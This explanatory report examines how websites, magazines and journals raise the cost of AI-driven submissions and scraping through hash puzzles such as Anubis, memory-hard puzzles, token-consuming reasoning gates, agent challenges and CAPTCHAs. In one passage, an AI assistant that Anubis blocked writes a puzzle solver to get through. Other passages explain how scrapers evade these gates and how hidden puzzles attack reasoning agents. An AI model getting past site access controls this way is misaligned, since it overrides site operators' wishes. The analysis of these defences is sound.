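When the magazine reopened in March 2023, it used a program Clarke had written to move suspicious stories into a separate queue. He reads that queue himself and bans an author only when he is certain. If he is only 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. A wrongly flagged story goes back to the main queue, usually after a delay of between a few hours and two weeks.

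This arrangement leaves the reward in place and puts very little burden on honest authors. It has kept the magazine open through surges much worse than the one that closed it. Most of the burden falls on Clarke, who has a substantial amount of extra reading to do. Thousands of bans have not ended the problem. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts an average of 1,233 submissions a month, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 more than the year before, and the number of suspicious stories that fell short of a ban rose by roughly the same amount. Apparently, almost all of the growth came from authors who may have used AI for part of the work.

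### Raising the cost or removing the reward

In terms of the break-even price, a ban or a fee raises *c*, while ending a bounty lowers *v*. Removing the reward works however cheap AI becomes, because if a report earns nothing, even a free one is not worth sending for the money. But genuine contributors lose their reward too. curl accepted this because Stenberg believed that the best researchers would report flaws without payment, and the number of real vulnerabilities that people reported afterwards suggests he was right. Clarkesworld can't do the same, because paying authors is part of its purpose.

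Sometimes the reward for a submission comes from someone other than its recipient. The management journal *Organization Science* has also struggled with a growing number of weak submissions since ChatGPT's release. In *More Versus Better* (2026), its editors attribute the growth to AI combined with the pressure on academics to publish. They reject many of the papers at the first screening, but each still takes up an editor's time. They also tested the role of incentives, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*. Business schools that had historically responded most strongly to a well-known ranking of publications also increased their submissions after ChatGPT's release, and the growth was concentrated in papers that showed signs of AI writing.

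Clarke noticed the same pattern among magazines, where those that paid well and were always open to submissions suffered most. AI made writing easier for everybody, but the floods seem to have been largest where success was worth the most. A journal can't change how universities reward their staff, and a court can't stop people from wanting compensation, so both have to make submitting harder or change how they handle what arrives. Many of the offices in Schmitz and colleagues' collection of surges in demand for public services are in this position.

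*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a journal of language technology, rejects papers written by AI without sending them to reviewers. *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) reports that some supposed authors had submitted several in a month. An editor checks each case by hand because software alone can't reliably identify AI-written papers. Rejecting papers before review saves the reviewers' time, but the sender loses almost nothing, so it does little to discourage another attempt. arXiv has instead capped the number of papers each person may submit.

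### Whom the effort kept out

Effort also deterred people who deserved to succeed. Mowshowitz notes that most people used to apply for far fewer jobs than they should have because applying was annoying. Many legal rights go unused because enforcing them costs too much. If AI lets more people use those rights, the courts will be busier, but some of the extra cases will be ones they should already have been hearing.

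There is some evidence that AI helps people who write badly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the proposal-writing tool on Freelancer.com. Workers with access to the tool wrote better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often, and weaker writers' letters improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but this did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more.

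How much unfairness AI removes depends on what the effort was measuring. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid more for proposals that engaged with the details of the job. They did not pay detectably more for good grammar, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills, though one might have expected them to reward fluent English, since many of the workers live in India or Pakistan. Reading a job post closely is part of doing the job well, so this effort was a reasonable test. But filling in a long form to claim a benefit tests patience and literacy, which have little to do with whether someone qualifies.

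The distinction also affects what should replace the effort. A software project that asks for a reproducer gets evidence that bears directly on the claim, and anyone with a real finding can usually provide it, even if their English is poor. Clarke worried that magazines would instead use easier tests, such as accepting stories only from authors they already knew or blocking whole countries that sent a lot of spam. Either would reduce spam but hurt the new and international writers whom open submissions are meant to find.

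## Hash puzzles, from Hashcash to Anubis

When a message no longer shows that its sender made an effort, the recipient can require the sender's computer to do work instead. Proof of work is a puzzle that takes computation to solve but almost none to check. Computer scientists first proposed it in 1992 to stop junk email. Since 2025, many websites have used it against AI scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train language models.

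### How the puzzle works

A hash function turns any text into a string of bits of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to predict a hash without computing it. The puzzle uses this unpredictability:

1. The recipient sets a text, called the challenge, and a difficulty *k*.
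2. The sender's computer adds a number to the end of the challenge and hashes the result.
3. If the hash starts with *k* zero bits, the computer submits the number. Otherwise it tries another.
4. The recipient hashes the challenge with the submitted number once and looks for the zeros.

Each bit is equally likely to be zero or one, so finding a hash with k required zero bits takes about 2ᵏ tries on average, or 65,536 for 16 bits. Each extra required bit doubles the average number of tries, but checking a solution still takes a single hash.

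Solving times vary a lot because failed tries bring the computer no closer to a solution. About half of all searches finish within 0.7 times the average, but one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the average and one in a hundred more than 4.6 times. If the average wait is two seconds, one visitor in a hundred waits more than nine seconds.

*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) traces the idea to Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, whose 1992 scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key. In 1997 Adam Back independently devised Hashcash, which needs no central authority. Each Hashcash challenge contains the recipient's address and the time, so a solution works for only one recipient, who can reject it if it is old or has already been used. A spammer therefore has to solve a separate puzzle for each recipient.

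### How hard the puzzle must be to stop spam

Laurie and Clayton calculated how much work each email would have to require to curb spam, first for a spammer who buys computers and then for one who hijacks them.

A computer bought for $500 and used for a thousand days cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. To make a profit of $100 a day from a hundred computers, a spammer needed each one to bring in $2. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email at the time, but had once charged 0.1 cents. Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return, because a mortgage lead or a mobile phone contract earned an advertiser enough to cover it. At 0.1 cents per email, a computer would bring in $2 by sending 2,000 emails. Limiting it to that number a day would require 43 seconds of work per email.

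The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which the researchers exempted. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times that. But a spammer would buy fast machines, and even with the best puzzle design of the time, the fastest computers were four times as fast as the slowest, which reduces the margin from 33 times to about 8.

Hijacked computers cost the spammer nothing, so Laurie and Clayton calculated the work each email should require from the amount of spam they were willing to tolerate. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails per day, so each email would have to take 346 seconds of work. The machines' owners might never notice, since the puzzles could run in the background.

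| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Work per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Headroom | 8 | 4 |
| Legitimate senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from one weekday's email at a large British internet provider, where Laurie and Clayton examined about 50,000 customers. Most sent very few emails, but a small number sent hundreds. The hourly limits affect far more people because a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all day and night, while many customers switched on a computer, sent a batch of email and switched it off.

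The 43-second figure depends heavily on the assumed price of 0.1 cents per email, or $1,000 per million. A few years later, the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign brought in only $7.86 per million. At that rate, a spammer paying $1 a day for each computer would have lost money if each message had taken 0.7 seconds of work. Headroom would then have been about 500 rather than 8, even after allowing for slow machines. But the extra headroom doesn't help against hijacked computers like Storm's.

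### Charging unknown senders more

Liu and Camp (2006) replied in *When Proof of Work Works* that senders need not all face the same puzzle. In their scheme, an email from an unknown address takes about 350 seconds of work. Once the address has sent 14 emails and the recipient's filter has detected no spam, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. If the filter then marks a message as spam, the next 14 emails each require the full work again.

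Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly marks 1% of legitimate email. Spammers spent about 349 seconds of computing per email, and legitimate senders about 52. Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes, since each one adds almost 80 minutes of computing for a legitimate sender. The average seems to leave out each newcomer's first 14 emails, which take more computing. Including them would raise it to about 96 seconds over the first hundred emails.

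Adding a puzzle could make a weak spam filter much more useful. Liu and Camp found that when the two were combined, the filter's accuracy made little difference to how much work spammers had to do. Even if the filter caught only 30% of spam, the chance of 14 spam emails in a row getting past it would be less than 1%, so a spammer would almost always face the full puzzle requirement. Laurie and Clayton had considered such combinations and expected them to be complicated and fragile.

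### Anubis and the cost of a pass

Email providers never widely adopted Hashcash. The programmer Xe Iaso revived the idea with Anubis, a program written to protect a server that stored code. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes scrapers that ignored requests to stay away and sometimes followed the same link several times within a second. Anubis now protects many open-source projects and other small sites.

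Small sites can receive heavy automated traffic. Ramblings of a Tampa engineer's *Anubis* (2026) describes a hobby site for video game statistics whose traffic rose from 50,000 requests a day to more than 4 million. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and crawlers made 80 to 95% of visits to the website of a New York State community group that publishes water quality data. The group was glad to share its data, but the crawlers slowed the site for human visitors.

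Before a new visitor can reach a website, Anubis sends a page containing a SHA-256 puzzle, which the browser solves by running JavaScript. The browser then receives a cookie, which it sends with later requests so that it doesn't have to solve another puzzle. The cookie normally lasts a week, so one solution can cover thousands of pages, whereas Hashcash requires a new solution for each email.

Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated what these passes would cost a scraper. By default, the puzzle requires 16 zero bits, or 2¹⁶ tries on average. A virtual machine that Google provides free of charge could make about 2²¹ tries a second, so each pass took about a thirty-second of a second. Ormandy took the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub as a rough count of the sites using it:

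$$\frac{11{,}508 \times 2^{16}}{2^{21}} \approx 360 \text{ seconds}$$

On this estimate, six minutes of computing a week would give a scraper access to every site that used Anubis.

NobodyNada, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected that a scraper needs more than one pass per site. Sites limit how many requests each internet address can make, so scrapers spread their requests over many addresses, often rented from households. A scraper using 500,000 addresses would need 500,000 passes, which would take about 4.3 hours of processor time and cost around 10 cents. If each pass took a full second of processor time, the cost would be $2 to $3 per site.

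This objection describes something that happens in practice. Symbiote, who runs a website, had just found more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses, or about two from each. But even after the correction, the price is extremely low, at ten cents for a million requests, which even Storm's pharmacy spammers could have afforded.

NobodyNada suggested that this might be enough if the aim is to make obeying a site's rate limits cheaper than evading them. A contributor to the Tildes discussion *anubis works* argues similarly that a scraper that keeps one address has to solve few puzzles, but the site can easily slow it down. If the scraper keeps changing addresses, it has to solve a puzzle for each one, which adds a little to the cost of evading the limit.

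Charging much more through hash puzzles isn't practical. jsnell, another commenter, estimated that a puzzle costing a scraper 2 cents per page would take two hours to solve on a server and ten on a phone. jsnell thought a site could impose perhaps a ten-thousandth of that before the delay became a problem for real users. At that level, a phone would take 3.6 seconds per page, and a scraper would pay $2 per million pages. A direct payment for each page crawled could be much higher because nobody would have to wait.

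All these calculations assume that the scraper pays for its processors. NobodyNada acknowledged that the puzzle is useless against a scraper that solves it on hijacked computers. It is unclear how common this is. Others in the discussion thought that household devices only relay the scraper's traffic while a server elsewhere does the computing. In that case the scraper does pay, but at the low rates above.

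### Why slow devices bear the burden

A site has to keep the puzzle easy enough for the slowest device its legitimate visitors use. Laurie and Clayton gave the example of a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a fast desktop computer and an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. Scraper operators can choose faster hardware than most visitors have.

A scraper can also choose which software it uses to solve the puzzle. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) compares a native program, compiled to run directly on the processor, with JavaScript in a browser. The table shows Zakaria's figures for 16 and 20 zero bits and extends them to 24.

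| Zero bits | Average tries | Native program | JavaScript in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

These times rest on Zakaria's rough assumption that the native program is 100 times faster. Ozy-666, in *67,751 Challenges, Not One Attempt*, measured a gap of only 3.2 times. The two figures probably differ mainly because Ozy-666 used WebAssembly, which lets browsers run compiled programs much faster than typical JavaScript. A scraper that uses graphics chips could widen the gap again.

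Ryabitsev-Prime found that bots had started solving puzzles with 20 zero bits. Raising the difficulty by one step on Anubis's scale, to 24 bits, left the site usable only for extremely patient people. One user reported waiting more than three minutes on a laptop. At Zakaria's rates, the same step would add a third of a second to a scraper's work.

The weekly pass also favours whoever reads the most pages, since someone who follows a link to read a single page must solve a whole puzzle for it. Zakaria estimates that even the default puzzle feels like a wait of one to five seconds, including the time to load the page. At two seconds each, Zakaria's illustrative figure of ten million solutions a day would take about 230 years of people's time every year. Zakaria calls this a regressive tax, because people with weak devices wait longer.

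Some visitors could not solve the puzzle at all. Iaso unhappily acknowledged at the launch that Anubis would lock out people who used text-only browsers, had switched off JavaScript or had old machines they couldn't update. Zakaria says screen readers are affected too. OSnews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option* reports that a later version offers a simpler check that works without JavaScript. Site operators decide whether to use it.

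### Memory-hard puzzles

Computers differ less in how quickly they read memory than in how quickly they calculate. In 2003, two research groups, one including Dwork and Naor, published puzzles that computers spend most of the solving time reading memory for. Laurie and Clayton took their fourfold difference in speed from one of these designs.

In September 2026, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would let site administrators choose a memory-hard puzzle based on the function Argon2id. The solver still searches for a result that starts with zeros, but each try must fill a block of memory and go through it several times. A graphics chip can run thousands of SHA-256 searches at once, but running that many Argon2id searches would require a separate block of memory for each. Iaso expects this to defeat people who ask an AI to write a fast solver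 for graphics chips.

Ozy-666, who runs a website that uses memory-hard puzzles, compared the two types in August 2026. All times below are for WebAssembly on the same server, and each Argon2id attempt used 32 megabytes of memory.

| | SHA-256, 20 zero bits | Argon2id, 4 zero bits |
|---|---|---|
| Time per try | 0.4 microseconds | 155 milliseconds |
| Average tries | 1,048,576 | 16 |
| Median time to solve | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
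| Advantage of a native program | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |

The last row suggests a modest improvement. If both puzzles keep a browser user waiting equally long, a native solver needs about 1.5 times as much processor time for Argon2id as for SHA-256. Ozy-666's solvers used about 1.4 seconds of processor time per pass, so at the price NobodyNada assumed, 500,000 passes would cost about $4.50 instead of 10 cents. Most of that increase comes from choosing a longer puzzle. These tests used ordinary processors, so they don't measure how much Argon2id would slow down graphics chips, where it should help most.

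Memory-hard puzzles also lose part of proof of work's advantage, because the server must run a slow function once to check each answer. Ozy-666's server spent 80 to 95 milliseconds on each Argon2id check, and the solver did only about 16 times as much work as the server. With SHA-256 at 20 bits, the solver does about a million times as much. At Ozy-666's speed, a processor core can check only about a dozen answers a second, which could become a bottleneck on a busy site.

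Legitimate users still face long waits. In a second set of 60 runs, the median wait was 1.2 seconds, but one run in ten took more than 5.7 seconds. Ozy-666 had expected memory-hardness to stop attackers from running many searches at once, but running searches in parallel slowed browsers more than native code. Four native searches running together kept 92% of their combined speed, while four in a browser kept 53%. Someone who opens several protected pages at once on a laptop is therefore slowed more than a scraper running native searches.

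Browsers without WebAssembly will have to run a slower JavaScript version. Iaso explains in *I hate compilers* that this fallback is meant to avoid locking people out, and promises only that it will finish eventually.

### Bots that never try the puzzle

Iaso explained at the launch that Anubis stopped scrapers because their software could not run the puzzle, however little it would have cost to solve. The most common AI scrapers could not run JavaScript, Iaso said, and most of the others lacked the modern browser features that Anubis required. Iaso also accepted that a scraper able to solve the puzzle would get in.

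Ozy-666's logs fit this explanation. On 7 August 2026, a flood of traffic from 923 addresses in 97 countries triggered 67,751 challenges in about twelve minutes. None of those addresses submitted any answer, right or wrong. A larger flood soon afterwards, with about 1.18 million requests, produced no answers either. Ozy-666 notes that it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the bots had no solver or had one and didn't use it. But solving all 67,751 puzzles would have taken roughly 26 hours of processor time, worth about 60 cents, so cost is an unlikely reason for the bots not to try.

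Other sites have chosen alternatives to Anubis. *How I protect my forgejo instance from AI Web Crawlers* describes replacing it with a short script that sets a cookie and reloads the page. The script has no puzzle and requires almost no computation, and the site's operator reports that it keeps the crawlers away. Andy (2025) wrote in *Re: Anubis for Debian Server?* that SourceHut, a code-hosting service, evaluated Anubis and then chose a tool without JavaScript challenges, but did not know how well the tool was working.

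Anubis has moved in this direction. TecharoHQ's release notes, *anubis v1.20.0*, include example rules that score each visitor for suspicious features. Mildly suspicious visitors only have to let their browser refresh the page. Moderately suspicious ones get a puzzle with 8 zero bits, which takes 256 tries on average, or about a ten-thousandth of a second on Ormandy's free machine. *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, the project's page on another site, reserves the 16-bit puzzle for highly suspicious visitors. This resembles Liu and Camp's scheme in that suspicion sets the difficulty, but the 8-bit puzzle requires so little computation that it can hardly deter anyone, and it serves instead to test whether the visitor can run the code.

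Measuring the drop in traffic cannot separate these effects. In *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a forum discussion among academic publishers, someone from the Finnish services Journal.fi and Edition.fi reports that Anubis cut traffic by 60 to 70%, with no reports of blocked visitors. That is a large benefit, even if some people gave up without reporting a problem. But the drop could have come from bots that couldn't solve the puzzle or from operators who decided that solving it wasn't worth the computation. *NGCaptcha* (2025), which proposes combining a hash puzzle with an image test, has the same limitation. Its experiment showed that the server blocked scripts that skipped the puzzle, but did not test whether the computation would deter people whose scripts could solve it.

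The reason matters because a missing solver is a one-time obstacle. Suppose adding one to a scraper takes a day of a programmer's time and costs $500. That may be too much trouble for a single small site, but spread over the 11,508 sites in Ormandy's estimate, it comes to about 4 cents each. Each site that adopts Anubis makes the solver more worthwhile to write, which weakens the protection for the others.

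Language models have also made the solver easier to write. When Anubis blocked an AI assistant that Zakaria had asked to read a discussion on a Linux mailing list, the assistant wrote a program that could solve the puzzle. Well before this, in August 2025, Codeberg, a code-hosting service based in Berlin, had found that crawlers had begun solving the challenges. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that Anubis had worked well there until then, and that the new crawling made the site extremely slow. Codeberg traced some of the bots to networks operated by Huawei. It had blocked certain address ranges, but because of a configuration error, the blocks did not cover the pages behind Anubis. The crawling stopped after Codeberg corrected the error.

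An AI agent that uses an ordinary browser doesn't need to write a solver, because the browser runs the puzzle automatically, as it would for a person. The puzzle also adds very little to the cost of a run. On top of 9 cents of inference, a default Anubis pass would cost about 0.00002 cents, and a memory-hard one like Ozy-666's about 0.0009 cents. To affect an agent's budget, a puzzle would have to consume something expensive, such as the tokens the agent uses to reason.

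## Puzzles that make language models spend tokens

All AI agents use tokens, so a website can impose a cost on them by setting a problem that takes many tokens to solve. Tokens are much more expensive than hashes. In one experiment, a model used 46,000 tokens to solve a difficult word puzzle. At a low current price, those tokens would cost about 2 cents, roughly 100,000 times as much as a default Anubis pass.

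### Reasoning gates

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, designed such puzzles to slow down agents that scrape websites or overload them with requests. They set four requirements:

- **Asymmetry:** the site can create and check a puzzle cheaply, but solving it is expensive.
- **Scalability:** the site can produce billions of different puzzles at low cost.
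- **Robustness:** there is no cheap shortcut, such as a web search or hired workers, and checking answers doesn't expose the server to attack.
- **Compatibility:** the site can adjust the difficulty, and simple agents that handle only text can take part.

They argue that existing puzzles each fail at least one of these requirements.

| Puzzle | Main problems |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Software and hired workers can solve it, and text-only agents can't see the images |
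| Hash puzzle | Graphics chips and hijacked computers solve it cheaply, and some agents can't run the software |
| Logic puzzle | An ordinary solver program can do the work |
| Coding task | The server has to run untrusted code to check the answer |
| Advanced mathematics or science | Experts have to write the questions, and models can memorise a small collection |

Their alternative is a text version of the rebus, a puzzle in which clues build up a word. The first letters of the answers to the clues spell a hidden word. In one easy example, the clues are the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (Iliad), the layering of social classes (stratification), a straight path in geometry (line), the research method of living among the people one studies (ethnography) and the study of society (sociology). The hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues.

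The site prepares its puzzles in advance:

1. A language model writes trial puzzles, and several models of different ability try to solve them. A puzzle counts as hard if only the strongest models succeed.
2. The site picks words and fields of knowledge at random from long lists. A model uses them to write new puzzles, with the trial puzzles as examples.
3. Another model discards puzzles that have no valid solution.
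4. The site stores each puzzle with a hash of its answer. When an agent replies, the site only has to compare two short strings.

In the test with the hardest puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle, and DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to reach a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues report the ratio of solving tokens to writing tokens as 9.2. The average ratio for models that reason at length was 6.4.

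The researchers also tested the gates on a website. An agent using a browser passed all ten attempts with each of two models, averaging 2 minutes 35 seconds with one and 4 minutes 50 seconds with the other. Agents that received the puzzle directly as text took 17 to 30 seconds. People took about 11 minutes and passed two of ten attempts without internet access and six of ten with it. Even at the average Russian wage, a hired worker would cost about $1 per attempt, so a business that hires people to solve the puzzles could not compete with a language model.

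The gate also stops ordinary human visitors. Kumar and colleagues suggest giving people without agents another way in, such as two-factor login. Abusers can use that route too, so the site gains little from an expensive puzzle if fake accounts are cheap.

### How the choice of model changes the charge

An abuser doesn't have to use a model that reasons at length. Kumar and colleagues tested several models on puzzles of mixed difficulty. The last column below divides tokens per attempt by success rate to estimate how many tokens an abuser would use per solved puzzle if the site allowed unlimited attempts with new puzzles.

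| Model | Correct answers | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 5,000 | 13,500 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 4,800 | 8,400 |
| o3 | 61% | 4,500 | 7,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 400 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 400 | 1,100 |

GPT-4o and Gemma answer without a long chain of reasoning. They fail more often than o3 but use less than a fifth as many tokens per success. The site could limit retries or use only hard puzzles. But o3, the best model in the test, solved only 30% of the hardest example puzzles, so doing so would also exclude many harmless agents.

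Kumar and colleagues looked for easier ways to solve the puzzles. Giving models many solved examples raised their success rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning, or further training on such puzzles, helped some small models slightly and made GPT-4o worse. These results are some evidence against an easy shortcut, but the researchers tried only these two methods. A solver could also use a word list. If a model has worked out seven letters of a ten-letter word, few English words will fit, and an ordinary program can find them without using tokens.

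### Admitting agents and excluding scripts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had trouble telling agents from scripts, which repeat fixed instructions without a language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found 17,000 people behind the network's 1.5 million supposed agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two apparent spam campaigns, probably run by one person using scripts, that made 7,179 posts. Both took place on 31 January 2026, shortly before Moltbook introduced a puzzle for agents.

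Several developers have built puzzles of this kind. *Prove You Are a Robot* (Secilmis) describes one that the company Browser Use offered to agents signing up for its service. The puzzle garbled a math problem with random capitals and symbols and spelled the numbers in a randomly chosen language. By August 2026 the company had retired it and told most users to give their agents an account key instead. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined five other designs and found that a short script could solve most of them without a model.

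The reading challenge that Xu and Li propose for proof-of-agentness is harder to solve with a script. The server chooses a random set of facts, which Xu and Li call the world state. It inserts these facts into a long report using a prepared template and computes the answer directly from the facts. The client receives only the report and the question, so it has to find the facts in the text.

One puzzle pairs a 624-word laboratory report with the question of which receptor, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of drug potency. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, appear among dozens of other numbers. The report also contains an early claim that the receptors behaved almost identically, which is retracted later. The server needs about a third of a millisecond to assemble a puzzle and check the answer, because it doesn't run a language model.

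Xu and Li gave 100 questions to each of eight models, which answered 96.5% correctly overall. The weakest scored 85% and two scored 100%. Answers used 1,647 tokens on average, more than 90% of them for reading the challenge. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

In tests, a script that looked for text near the question's keywords got 21% right, and another that used fixed patterns got 4%. If the site allows free retries, the first script would get in after about five attempts, each taking 3 milliseconds. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to about 1%. The average model would still pass about 90% of the time but would use three times as many tokens.

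The server in this experiment had only 40 report templates, so an abuser could collect examples of each and pay once for a strong model to write a program that extracts the facts. The abuser's scripts could then pass without using a model. Xu and Li acknowledge that repeated challenges may reveal the templates and recommend replacing them periodically, which would add to the site's costs.

Even a perfect check would admit agents that produce junk. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts for *Form Without Function* and found that 10% were flagged as spam. They also found that about 65% of the comments they analysed had no argumentative connection to the post above. Scripts may have written some of these comments, but an agent given a vague instruction to take part can easily write them too.

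### The charge in money

Model prices determine what these puzzles cost an abuser. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the eight models that Xu and Li tested, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Its predecessor cost ten times as much in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. The table applies both prices to the same token counts. The first row uses the count measured for Haiku 5.5, and the other rows assume that it would need as many tokens as the models Kumar and colleagues tested.

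| Challenge | Tokens | Cost at the 2025 price | Cost at the current price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading challenge | 2,287 input, 66 output | 0.26 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Rebus, average attempt by a reasoning model | 4,400 output | 2.2 cents | 0.22 cents |
| Hardest rebus, DeepSeek R1 | 46,000 output | 23 cents | 2.3 cents |

The reading challenge costs a similar amount at DeepSeek's prices, about 0.03 cents at the off-peak rates that TechNode (2026) reported for V4.1 Flash. The cost can also rise for a while. Willison reported that the earlier V4 Flash launched at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* later listed $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak, which would have raised the cost of the same challenge by about 75%.

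A fixed number of tokens will probably give less protection over time as prices fall. If prices fell tenfold, a site would have to demand ten times as many tokens to keep the same charge, and the typical report in Xu and Li's test would grow from about 820 words to 8,200. The site would also have to keep track of the cheapest model that can pass, since a new one could suddenly lower the charge.

### Whether the charge makes abuse unprofitable

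The ratio of solving cost to generating cost doesn't determine whether abuse is profitable. If a site could generate the same rebus with a tenth as many tokens, the ratio would rise from about 9 to 90, but the abuser would pay the same to solve it. Xu and Li's server does almost no work, so its ratio is much higher, but its challenge costs an abuser much less to solve than a rebus.

A puzzle deters abuse when solving it costs more than the profit from an attempt. At Haiku 5.5's price, a reading challenge for every message would cost $262 per million messages, far more than the $7.86 per million that the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned. Personalised phishing is harder to deter. If each email earned 32 cents and cost 3 cents to write, even the 2.3-cent rebus would leave most of the profit. If each email earned only 3.2 cents, an average rebus attempt, at 0.22 cents, would just remove the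 profit.

These comparisons assume a new puzzle for each message. If one pass covers a thousand requests, the reading challenge costs only 0.000026 cents per request. Stolen model accounts also undermine reasoning gates, much as hijacked computers undermine hash puzzles.

The site also has to pay to generate the puzzles. At Haiku 5.5's output price, a rebus that takes 4,900 tokens to write costs about a quarter of a cent. In the flood that Ozy-666 recorded, bots triggered 67,751 challenges without answering any. If each had been a new rebus, the site would have spent about $166 on puzzles while the bots spent nothing on solving them. The site could save money by reissuing unanswered puzzles, but bots could then collect them and reuse the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generation still costs more than they would like, and expect large companies, such as model providers, to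 run the gates as a service. Model providers that did so would also be selling the tokens that agents need to solve the puzzles.

### What harmless agents pay

Harmless agents may pay more than abusive ones, because an abuser would choose the cheapest model that can pass. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so an agent running on Opus would pay about 1 cent for the same reading challenge. A harmless agent could also hand the puzzle to a cheaper model, but its developer would have to set this up.

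The puzzle can keep adding to the bill after the agent has solved it. If the agent resends its history at every step and takes another 50 steps, it will pay for the 2,287-token puzzle 50 more times. Even with Anthropic's maximum discount of 90% for repeated text, those 50 readings would cost five times as much as the first. An abuser can avoid the extra cost by solving the puzzle in a separate conversation.

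Xu and Li suggest reducing the number of challenges by watching how clients browse. In an experiment with 12 people and several kinds of bots and agents, four statistical classifiers correctly distinguished people, scripts and agents in 95.8% of test visits on average. But the dataset was small, and a script that imitates an agent's behaviour could avoid the puzzle.

Both agents and sites use electricity on these puzzles, and the answers have no value to anyone. Kumar and colleagues propose replacing them with puzzles that require useful computation, but have not designed one. Doing so would be difficult, because the agent's work is useful to the site only if the site doesn't already know the answer, and the site then needs another way to check it.

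### Charging only suspected abusers

Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, propose giving tasks that use many tokens only to suspected scammers. Their system, TokenTrap, replies to a scam agent with requests that reveal nothing about the victim but take a lot of work. For example, it asks a group of cooperating agents to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. One agent collects numerical evidence, another proposes a theory, and a third rejects the result because it isn't a proof, so the group starts again.

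Over 50 rounds, this used 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as a conversation without such a task, depending on how the agents were organised. This ratio is also a poor guide to profit. A 15-round run used 249,813 tokens, which would cost at most 12 cents with Haiku 5.5. A scammer who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim in a hundred can afford that for every conversation. The operator can also limit the number of turns or tell the agent to drop any conversation that strays from the scam. Wasting an hour leaves a human scammer less time for other victims, but an operator can run another copy of the agent.

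Hiding such puzzles in ordinary web pages would also affect harmless agents. *OverThink* (2025) treats hidden puzzles as an attack. Its decoy Sudoku puzzles made three reasoning models use an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens, almost five times as many as an average rebus attempt. A visible gate at least lets an agent leave before using tokens on the puzzle.

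## CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, whereas the rebuses and reading challenges that some sites set for agents are easy for a language model and slow for a person. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a test that a program can generate and mark, that most people can pass, and that existing programs can't. They argued that a CAPTCHA would be useful whether or not anyone could write a program that passed it. If nobody could, websites would have a way to tell people from machines, and if somebody could, that person would have solved a hard problem in AI.

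The bet leaves out a third possibility, that the abuser pays people to take the test. A CAPTCHA can't distinguish a genuine customer from a worker who solves puzzles for someone else's program. Solving CAPTCHAs therefore had a market price long before AI could do it reliably.

### From puzzles to hidden scores

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As software became able to read them, websites began asking visitors to recognise objects in photographs, and then to drag, rotate or click things in order. In 2018, according to a timeline from Rutgers University, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 replaced the visible puzzle with a risk score calculated in the background. Such systems examine the visitor's browser and connection, and often how the visitor types and moves the mouse. The website then decides whether to admit the visitor, refuse them, or ask for more proof.

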